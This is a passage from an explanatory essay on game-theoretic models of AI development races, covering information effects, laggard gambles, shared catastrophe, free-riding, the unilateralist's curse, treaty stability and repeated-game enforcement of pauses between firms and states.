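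Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how much they want to avoid a disaster. A state that cares a great deal about avoiding one takes fewer precautions when its rival cares less, because the rival's haste makes it harder to win safely.

### Why knowing more can help or hurt

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing where they stand in the race can make things worse, although it might be expected to make teams act more sensibly. The table below applies their formulas to two teams. "Private" means that each team knows only its own capability, and "public" means that both teams know both.

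| Two teams | Chance of disaster: no knowledge | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It is a less plausible description of today's companies, which sell competing products and can compare them.

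When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take less care than stronger ones. In the first row, each team sets its safety at half its capability, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak.

When the teams' capabilities are public knowledge, the danger depends on the gap between them. The leader can take precautions up to the point where overtaking it would become worthwhile. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it can choose a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could overtake it only by abandoning safety entirely, and a victory that is certain to end in disaster is worth nothing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, because its rival would have to go below 0.3 to win and would rather let the leader succeed. Two teams that know they are almost level have hardly any room for precautions.

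All this assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number m, "decisiveness", which measures how reliably the leader wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 88 per cent when m is 20. For two states that know they are equally capable and have an enmity of 1, the equilibrium safety level is 2/m once m is above 2, so it falls from 0.5 when m is 4 to 0.2 when m is 10.

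Public knowledge therefore leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut their precautions if they learn they are close. The second effect is strong only if a small lead matters a lot. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and less dangerous below that. As m falls, closely matched states quickly become more careful because cutting precautions no longer gains them much. With private knowledge, a weak state changes more slowly because it expects to be behind and still sees a gamble as its best chance.

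Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody is sure which research will succeed, and more decisive near the end. If so, openness about capabilities would reduce danger at first and increase it later. This is hard to apply to AI because developers disagree about how close the end is and nobody has measured m.

The historical evidence is also thin. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about Soviet production. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented this race. The case shows a state speeding up because it wrongly thought it was behind, but the danger came more from the number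 of missiles than from neglecting safety in building them.

The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build it, soon grew enormously. Until the Trinity test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although calculations had made this seem very unlikely. But Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. A race with Germany can't explain those risks, so institutional momentum or other aims must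 have mattered too.

### When a laggard gambles

In the models above, a state that knows it is far behind tends to give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), explains why it might keep competing instead. In their model, states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. Waiting makes deployment safer but gives the rival a chance to deploy first. A laggard can therefore try to win by immediately deploying a cruder, less safe version.

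A simple example shows when this makes sense. Suppose that a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, and that losing does it a harm of e, while a disaster does it a harm of 1. If it deploys now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of losing. Its expected harm from deploying is 0.1 + 0.6e, which is less than e, the harm from waiting, if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, with the same chance of disaster, deploying would make sense only if e were above about 0.67. The worrying laggards are therefore those that badly want to avoid losing and have a realistic chance of winning.

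If such a laggard caught up, it might become more careful, because it could compete without using a technology it barely understood. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. So some lagging states will relax when they learn that they are far behind, but those with a usable system and a strong fear of losing may deploy at once.

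Safety research can also backfire in this model. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of winning, a laggard with an e of 0.2 prefers to wait. Suppose researchers halve the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 per cent. Deploying now has an expected loss of 0.18, less than the 0.2 from waiting, so the laggard deploys, and the risk from this laggard rises from zero to 5 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. It doesn't mean that safety research is generally harmful, because halving the risk still helps if the laggard was going to deploy anyway, and a large enough improvement makes up for the extra willingness to deploy.

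### A catastrophe that cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even the risk of a severe disaster might not make everyone stop. In its scenario, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, and the first to do so wins the whole prize. If the system goes wrong, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of working safely and success is worth 40 to the winner. Deploying reduces a state's payoff by 8, and a catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by 200. The state that deploys first expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 200 − 8, or −16. The state that comes second expects −40, because it gets no prize but faces the same 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0. But if one of them is going to deploy, each would rather be first,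 because −16 is better than −40.

If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the first state expects −376 and the second −400. Going first is still better by 24, because the expected harm from the catastrophe appears in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of cases in which states deploy despite an expected loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region, making many more races irrational for the players as a group. The region covers prizes worth between 10 and 60 when the catastrophe is 200, and between 10 and 510 when it is 2,000.

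This result assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same time and with the same chance of disaster. Tan acknowledges that he is modelling a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default. If the rival would hold back, a state would get −16 from rushing and 0 from holding back, so it would hold back too. If both rush and each has an even chance of being first, each expects −28, which is still better than the −40 from holding back alone. The game is therefore a stag hunt in which each player already assumes the other will race.

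The result also weakens if the rival would take a little longer to deploy, because in Tan's model more time for safety research makes a system more likely to be safe. A state does better by waiting for its rival to deploy than by deploying now if the rival's extra research raises the chance of safety from 80 per cent to more than 92 per cent. If the catastrophe is a loss of 2,000, the chance only has to rise above about 81.2 per cent. So once a rival's timing can vary, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one favours waiting.

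Tan also considers a developer that thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75. With a catastrophe of 200, coming second is now worth −50 instead of −40, so going first is better by 34 instead of 24. In this case, a worse catastrophe gives the developer more reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public arguments of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If several developers reason this way, at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

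In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about how the size of the danger affects racing. In their model, two firms keep adjusting how fast they develop AI, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or keep pace with safety knowledge. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

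The two models differ mainly in what a player can achieve by stopping. Tan's player can't reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses gives safety knowledge time to catch up, and its rival adds no danger while it is still behind. Tan's conclusion is therefore more relevant to two developers who are ready to deploy, and Fudenberg and Koh's to a developer that has some lead over its rival. Restraint is harder to sustain, though, if firms can hide how advanced their systems are.

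### Cutting safety without deciding to

Developers may also become less careful without anyone calculating the best response to a rival. Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which successful strategies spread because others copy them or because the players who use them grow. In its standard formula, the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows if its payoff is above average and shrinks if it is below.

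Suppose hasty developers earn 5 a year and careful ones earn 4, but accidents caused by haste cost every developer 3. Hasty developers are left with 2 and careful ones with 1. Investors and staff move to the hasty firms, even though each firm would earn 4 if all were careful. Harm that falls equally on everyone has no effect on which strategy does better, as in Tan's model. The evolutionary version doesn't require developers to predict what their rivals will do or understand why careful firms are disappearing.

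Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an evolutionary model by Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) of a technology race within one country, in which government purchasing and taxes on development can encourage cooperation and reduce risk. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an evolutionary approach to study how AI developers, users and regulators adapt to one another.

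These models suit an industry with many firms and frequent, survivable accidents. They fit less well when there are a few leading companies and a disaster might happen only once, because selection needs time to work. They may still describe gradual, everyday changes in hiring, funding and release schedules better than a model in which each company makes a single deliberate choice.

### Does safety always slow a developer down?

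Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues both assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's performance in the race by one unit. This assumption strongly affects the results. Suppose that in the first example above (two teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities), a unit of safety lowers performance by only half a unit. Cutting safety then helps a team half as much, and both teams choose complete safety instead of 0.5. Five teams would choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, and would choose complete safety only if the loss of performance fell to a fifth of a unit.

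Some safety work probably puts developers at less of a disadvantage than these models assume. Customers don't want a system that ignores their instructions or fails unpredictably, so a company has to solve some of these problems to sell anything. A company also has its own reason to avoid causing a disaster that would bankrupt it but not its rivals, although Stafford and colleagues find that competition can still push developers into taking such risks.

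But customers pay for the safety they can see. They have less reason to reward a company for guarding against a rare catastrophe, or for delaying a release because a test gave an ambiguous result. Suppose that in the same example the first 0.6 of safety doesn't slow teams down, because it also improves the product, and the rest slows them as much as before. Each team would then stop at 0.6, whether there were two teams or five. Commercial incentives would keep competition from pushing safety any lower, but there would still be a 40 per cent chance of disaster. How reassuring this is depends on whether the work that customers reward also prevents the worst outcomes.

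Tan's evidence that companies sacrifice safety for speed includes OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than existing systems. OpenAI made the decision after both of the team's leaders resigned. It may show something about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show how much the team's work had slowed the company down, which we would need to know to apply the models.

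Security can also help a developer by protecting its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is, so a theft that closes the gap also removes its reason to be careful. Stafford and colleagues likewise warn that leaks could make a laggard that was too weak to compete capable enough to gamble. But if a rival already has a usable system and is desperate to win, protecting the lead may keep that rival in the position where it is most likely to deploy too soon.

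Safety work that improves a product can increase the danger if it makes a more powerful system usable. A company that learns to control a system well enough to sell it, but not well enough to prevent a rare disaster, has a reason to release a system it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory.

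## What changes when there are more than two players?

Armstrong and colleagues let any number of teams compete, but most of the other models above have two players. Tan calls the symmetric two-player race standard in economic models of this kind, and one reason is simplicity. If each player chooses between racing and restraint, two players have four possible outcomes and ten players have 1,024.

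Some two-player results also hold for larger groups. In Tan's race, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's comparison however many players there are. But a two-player model can't include a player who benefits from an agreement without joining it, or a third party who ruins an agreement between two others. It also can't show how many players have to agree before restraint is worthwhile.

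### Who the players are

The parties to AI development differ in what they can do to the race:

- Frontier developers, the few companies with the most capable systems, can push the frontier forward or stop pushing. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
- Makers of open-weight models publish their models' parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and its maker can't take it back.
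- The American and Chinese governments can bind companies on their own territory, pay for development, restrict exports and negotiate with each other.
- Other states can regulate their own markets, host data centres or refuse to sign a treaty. A few have more leverage, such as the Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.
- Chip suppliers, such as the American designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, can hold up every developer that depends on them, but they make their money by selling.
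- Investors build nothing themselves, but they can make restraint expensive.

In September 2026, when the heads of the four American companies called for slower development, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars. Martin describes the likely market reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, and AI stocks did fall that week. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said safety concerns would delay its listing. Investors can punish one slow company by moving their money to a faster one, but they have less scope to do this if all the companies slow down together.

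### Free-riding

If one developer's restraint makes the world safer, every other developer benefits, including those that keep racing. Each would therefore like the others to be the ones that hold back. This is free-riding, and it tends to get worse in larger groups, because a developer that holds back bears the whole burden of its restraint and receives a smaller share of the benefit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much one laboratory could reduce the risk by acting alone. In its model, every laboratory initially devotes half of its resources to research, and the risk is 75 per cent. When one laboratory cuts its research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their resources, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If all the laboratories made the same cut, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent, so one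 laboratory acting alone achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would.

Free-riding is a small part of the problem in this model. If the laboratories no longer competed for the lead but still ignored the harm they did to one another, the risk would be about 12 per cent. Competition for the lead accounts for 91 per cent of the difference in risk between the race and full coordination. These figures depend on how strongly the laboratories respond to the prize. The model sets that response to make the race match an assumed starting point, so the figures are better as an illustration than as a forecast.

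More competitors can also make safety harder to afford. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-player laboratory race described earlier to as many as five companies. In each round the companies divide a benefit of 4 according to their speed. Unsafe companies are one and a half times as fast, and safe ones pay a cost of 1. Two safe companies earn 1 each, four break even, and five lose 0.2 each, while five unsafe companies would earn 0.8 each. Profits fall because the market stays the same size however many companies share it. If new companies brought in new customers, profits would fall less.

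### When one builder is enough

Restraint may be a weakest-link problem, in which a group's restraint is only as effective as that of its least restrained member. In Grace's safety-or-suicide race, any developer that goes ahead creates the whole risk of doom, so nine developers that hold back achieve nothing if a tenth does not.

Adding players greatly increases the trust that each one needs. With a 50 per cent chance of doom, a player in Grace's game should abstain only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose the same threshold applies to a developer with nine rivals, all of whom must hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about 97.5 per cent likely to hold back, because 0.975 to the ninth power is about 0.8. If each is only 80 per cent likely to, which would be enough with a single rival, the chance that all nine hold back is 13 per cent.

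But rivals' decisions can be linked. A law that covers all nine companies might have a 90 per cent chance of coming into force and surviving. If it does, each company obeys it with a probability of 99 per cent, and if it doesn't, they all race. Each company is then about 89 per cent reliable, far below 97.5 per cent, yet the chance that all nine hold back is 82 per cent. If nine companies with the same individual reliability decided independently, that chance would be only 35 per cent. Under the law, adding companies does much less to reduce the chance that all hold back, because their decisions depend mostly on whether the same law is in force.

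A shared chip supply can do the same. If all nine companies need new chips from one supplier, the outcome depends mainly on whether that supplier delivers, rather than on nine uncertain decisions. That one decision needs to be reliable, but a government might lift its export restrictions, and a developer might have stockpiled chips or found another source.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a further step, merging the competing projects into a single global one that could balance development against safety research without pressure from rivals. The paper also acknowledges that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states and could become powerful compared with any one of them.

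The least careful builder does not always determine the overall risk. If ten builders each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent. It falls to 61 per cent if one builder stops and to 10 per cent if nine do, so partial restraint helps. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, what the other builders do matters little until one of them catches up.

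### The most optimistic judge decides

A large group can go wrong even if nobody in it is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who can each do something that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each may misjudge whether the action would do more good than harm. If each follows their own judgement, the action goes ahead as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile. The group's decision therefore depends on its most optimistic member, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong.

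In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. If the true value is −1, one person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The chance is lower when the harm is more obvious. If the true value is −2, it is about 21 per cent with ten people.

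Bostrom and colleagues' examples include the design of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of the American magazine The Progressive worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model is a similar decision. One company can do it without the others' consent and can't undo it. Developing a frontier system fits the model less well because developers also expect to profit, so the curse adds to the selfish motives discussed above. Developers also read much of the same research, so their errors probably aren't independent. If they share a mistake, ten developers' judgments are closer to a single judgment than to ten independent ones.

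A person who understands the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest asking what you should believe if your decision matters, which it does only if everyone else has decided not to act. If good and bad initiatives are equally common and the true values vary as much as the errors, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason. But a company can learn from its rivals' restraint only if it knows the reason for it, and rivals that keep their weights secret may simply want to sell access to their models.

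Voting also works well in the model. If the true value is −1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five people would act, but only about a 3 per cent chance that a majority would approve. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that deciding who votes is difficult. Some people can't carry out an initiative precisely because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out everyone who chose not to start one because they thought it was a bad idea.

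The curse also applies in reverse when every party must ratify a treaty, because the party with the lowest opinion of the treaty decides whether it passes. With the same errors, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of five well-meaning parties will block a treaty whose true value is +1. Requiring unanimity therefore protects against rash action by one player but makes joint restraint easier to block.

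History gives only mixed support for discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what we now call progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, though they add that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too hostile to independent thought. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on their concession. We can learn little from either side's examples about a mistake that nobody survives, because every mistake in the historical record left someone alive to record it.

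### The smallest group that gains

In 1969, a hockey player told Newsweek that not wearing a helmet was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, uses this as an example of a large class of problems in which many people face the same either-or choice and each person's choice affects the others. For simplicity, he assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that only the number of people making each choice matters.

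Schelling extends the prisoner's dilemma to many players and defines k as the smallest number who, by cooperating, end up better off than if everyone had defected, even though the rest still defect. A group of at least k players has a reason to cooperate without waiting for the others, although its members will resent the free riders, who do even better.

In an example with ten developers and invented payoffs, a developer loses 8 by holding back. For each developer that holds back, every developer that races gains 1 and every restrained developer gains 1.5. Restrained developers gain more because they also share their safety research.

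| Number holding back | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do. Even if the other nine hold back, it gets 9 by racing and only 7 by holding back too. But if six developers hold back while the other four race, those six get 1 each, which is more than the 0 they would get if everyone raced. If only five held back, they would each get less than 0, so k is 6.

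How k changes as players are added depends on the problem. Schelling compares whaling with building a lighthouse. If enough other ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can benefit from their own restraint. But a group of shipowners large enough to spread the cost can pay for a lighthouse and benefit from it, no matter how many others use the light for free. A pause in AI development resembles restraint in whaling if newcomers can continue the work that others have paused. Paying for safety research that anyone can use is closer to building a lighthouse.

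In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary and very pessimistic working paper, Dasdan (2025) credits Schelling with the insight that the incentive to defect grows with the number of players. Schelling's own examples are less gloomy. An outsider can catch more whales when more whalers hold back, but each new contributor to a lighthouse has to pay less as more shipowners contribute.

Schelling also shows when a two-player model is a reasonable simplification. Suppose two governments can each bind a bloc of five of the ten developers in the table. If one bloc races, the other does better by racing too, getting 0 per developer instead of −0.5. If one bloc holds back, the other does better by also holding back, getting 7 per developer instead of 5. The two governments are therefore in a stag hunt, even though the ten developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling finds that with other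 payoffs, two equal blocs can be in harmony, chicken or a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about which game describes AI may therefore just be counting different players.

### Why outsiders stay outside

No authority above states can enforce a treaty between them, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Barrett (1998) asks how many states such a treaty can include. In one version of his model, he assumes that every state that signs will comply, so that he can study free-riding separately from cheating.

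In his example, five countries can each pay 4 to provide a benefit of 3 to all five. If all five paid, each would gain 11. But only two sign an agreement to pay. They gain 2 each, and the three outsiders gain 6 each. A third country would gain 5 by joining instead of 6, so it stays out. Neither member leaves, because the other would then stop paying and both would gain nothing.

Membership thus depends on a credible threat by the others to stop paying if one country leaves. If four of the five countries were paying, they would still gain 8 each, so they wouldn't stop just to punish the fifth. The more valuable cooperation is, the fewer countries are needed to make it worthwhile, and the more can stay outside without ending it. In another of Barrett's examples, each of 150 countries can pay 149 to give every country a benefit of 1. All 150 can cooperate because the others would gain nothing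 by continuing if one left, but each country gains only 1 when they all take part.

This is why large treaties tend either to require little of their members or to be unstable. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an exception in that nearly every country joined. Barrett attributes this partly to the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members, which made staying outside costly. Industrial countries also had so much to gain from banning the chemicals that each would have done so alone.

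Barrett's model assumes identical countries, but AI developers and governments differ. His result also depends on partial cooperation being worth something to those who cooperate. If a single developer outside the agreement would create the whole danger, the remaining members would have no reason to keep cooperating after one left. Their threat to resume racing would then be credible, and a developer that understood this would gain nothing by leaving, provided that the others could detect its departure and respond in time. This weakest-link structure therefore reduces free-riding, but it also means that the agreement needs every member and that a single optimistic member or a single mistake can end it.

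### Which group would be enough for AI?

For climate change, VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* suggests negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters, and argues that emissions would still fall if the talks broke down into two or three competing treaties. A small group looks promising for AI too, since only a few companies are at the frontier. But a country with small emissions does little damage by staying outside a climate treaty, whereas an AI developer outside an agreement may catch up with the members and pass them.

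If the main danger comes from systems more advanced than today's, the smallest sufficient group is therefore everyone who could build one before the group has made good use of its pause. Its size depends on the lag, the time outsiders need to reach the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's model can be used to calculate how much lag is enough. Suppose the leaders are three months of full-speed development beyond what safety research can handle, and safety research advances at half the full speed of AI development. The leaders then have to pause for six months. If the nearest outsider is twelve months behind and keeps racing, the leaders end the pause six months ahead. If the outsider is only three months behind, it reaches the frontier when the leaders have closed only half of the safety gap.

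In one of Fudenberg and Koh's two equilibria, the outsider stops once it catches up. In the other, it keeps racing, and a leader that expects this may never pause.

Comparing released models gives only a rough estimate of the lag, because developers may have better systems they haven't released. The lag may also change once the leaders stop. Outsiders that learn from the leaders' products and publications would slow down, while those held back mainly by a shortage of chips might catch up faster.

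Open-weight models shrink this margin. A company that would have been two years behind on its own can download the best open model and start from there. It is then only as far behind as that model, plus the time it needs to obtain chips and learn to improve the model. Some dangerous uses, such as getting help with a cyberattack, require only running the model, so for these even that extra delay largely disappears. Once an open model reaches the level at which the leaders paused, anyone with suitable hardware has the capabilities that worried them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

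An agreement among frontier developers therefore has to include the makers of the best open-weight models, or it will last only until those models catch up. The unilateralist's curse is strongest here, because one release is enough to make a model widely available. But openness also lets outside researchers study a model and find its faults, so a release may do more good than harm, in which case it is fortunate that one optimistic developer can go ahead without the others.

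Chip suppliers can protect the margin, because downloading a model is easy but training a better one takes a great many chips. They could also penalize developers that stay outside by cutting off their chips, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions. In the example with ten developers, six hold back and four race. A seventh would get 2.5 by joining and 6 by staying out, so losing access to chips would have to lower its payoff from staying out by more than 3.5 for it to join. The thresholds for the eighth, ninth and tenth are lower (3, 2.5 and 2), so a penalty large enough to bring in the seventh would bring in the other three. The penalty would work only on developers that couldn't get chips elsewhere, and a supplier is unlikely to turn away paying customers unless a government requires it.

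## Can rivals hold back when nobody can enforce it?

A government can bar its chip suppliers from selling to a company that races, but nobody can give orders to both the US and Chinese governments. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard and what it would take.

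Without an outside enforcer, the players themselves have to make cheating unprofitable. They can refuse to cooperate in future with any player that cheats, or sabotage its project before it succeeds.

### Punishing a cheat later

Players who expect to meet again can reward or punish each other for what they do today. In the simplest strategy, called a grim trigger, a player holds back until the other races and then races forever.

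Suppose that in every round T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. If both always hold back, each gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player that races gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that weight, cheating and restraint are both worth 6. A player who cheats gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round, so restraint lasts if the players care enough about later rounds. The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the formula because only the victim receives it.

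The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to race forever does best by racing too. For the same reason, racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however much the players care about the future. Repetition therefore makes a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because restraint becomes possible but each player still has to believe that the other will choose it.

A "round" here is the time it takes to notice a cheat and respond. If a state discounts future benefits at 10 per cent a year and sees a 20 per cent yearly risk that the contest will end for some unrelated reason, the weight it puts on the next round falls to 0.5 when a round lasts about 2.3 years. The state gains from cheating only when its rival would take longer than that to respond.

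### What if cheating ends the game?

Some opponents of a pause argue that none of this applies to superintelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union could expect their rivalry to continue, so each stood to lose later if it cheated. The first player to build superintelligence might gain a permanent advantage and leave its rivals no later chance to punish it. These critics add that nobody could detect cheating in time, because a data centre training a forbidden system may look much like one doing permitted safety research.

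Players can sustain cooperation even in a game that is certain to end eventually, although people sometimes claim that cooperation needs a positive chance of the game never ending. Suppose that a player values the next round at 95 per cent of the present one if it happens, and that it always has an 80 per cent chance of happening. The weight on the next round is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, well above the 0.5 needed. Yet the game has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting another 20 rounds, and no chance of lasting forever.

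A constant chance of another round can sustain restraint if it is high enough. But if both players knew which round was the last, they would race in it, because nobody could punish cheating afterwards. They would then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and so on back to the present. Restraint unravels similarly if everyone expects the chance of continuing to fall below the required level and stay there. Abraham and colleagues' finding that threats weaken as AGI seems closer follows the same pattern.

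The objection is much stronger without the claim about endless play. A cheat that ends the game by winning avoids the punishment that was supposed to deter it, whereas a game that ends by chance ends for honest players and cheats alike.

Suppose the weight on the next round is 0.9. With the payoffs above, permanent restraint is worth 30, while cheating and then being punished is worth 14, with 5 coming at once and 9 later. Now suppose the cheat might win outright before its rival responds, and that victory would be worth 100 instead of the 9. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of winning is above about 18 per cent, even though 0.9 is far more than the weight that restraint normally requires.

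This calculation assumes that the winner is safe. If winning carried a 40 per cent chance of a disaster worth −100, its expected value would fall from 100 to 20. Even a player that cheated and was certain to finish first would get only 25, less than the 30 from restraint. So the objection is strong when a player thinks it could build superintelligence secretly and fairly safely. A player that expects to lose control of the system has much less to gain by cheating, whether or not anyone can punish it.

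Even poor monitoring can deter hidden cheating if neither player can win outright. With a weight of 0.9, restraint holds if the rival has at least an 11 per cent chance in each round of noticing that a player is cheating, because the cheater risks losing a long and valuable future. But if a player can win outright after only five rounds of cheating, an 11 per cent chance of detection in each round gives it about a 55 per cent chance of winning before anyone notices. Hidden cheating and the possibility of outright victory are therefore a much stronger objection together than separately. How well inspectors could detect a forbidden project is a practical question for the discussion of policy below.

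### Two firms that choose their speed

The grim trigger also appears in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the model described earlier in which two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge improves. Fudenberg and Koh measure speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge sets a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which disaster may strike. Stopping above the threshold doesn't remove the hazard, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

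A firm progressing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both do this, each firm's profits grow at α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing this game. Under "racing", both firms always go at full speed. Under "pacing", a firm that is behind goes at full speed, while the leader chooses when to slow down or pause so the other can catch up. Once the two are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g, so neither creates any danger.

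Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.3 a year, g is 0.5, and firms discount the future at a rate r of 0.3. Suppose also the hazard is a constant h whenever the leader is above the threshold, and both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at half of 0.2, or 0.1, so each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5, times its current yearly profit. If they race, profits grow at 0.2 but may end at any time, so each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + h) times its current yearly profit. The two values are equal when h is 0.1, a risk of roughly 10 per cent a year. If h is higher, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing.

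In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both players also prefer joint restraint to joint defection, but joint restraint isn't an equilibrium. It is one here because each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond at once. A firm that breaks away can't build a lead before its rival races too, so it only replaces joint pacing with joint racing. In the earlier formula, this means that the temptation payoff lasts for no time.

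But pacing doesn't become the only equilibrium as soon as h passes 0.1. If a leader at the threshold slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up half of its own growth, a loss of 0.25 a year. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if h is above 0.25. When both firms slow down, each has a net loss of only 0.1, because it also suffers less from its rival's progress.

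When the hazard is constant, the general boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below the first, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Between them, both are equilibria, and above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. These regions resemble games described earlier. Below 0.1, the firms are in something like deadlock, since both would rather race together than hold back together. Between 0.1 and 0.25, they are in a stag hunt, and above 0.25, they are in something close to harmony.

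The deadlock region may be the most worrying for everyone outside the firms. At a hazard of 0.05, the firms race willingly, although they face about a 39 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. They race because they count only their own lost profits, which are too small to make them stop, and not because they fail to coordinate. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took the harm to society into account.

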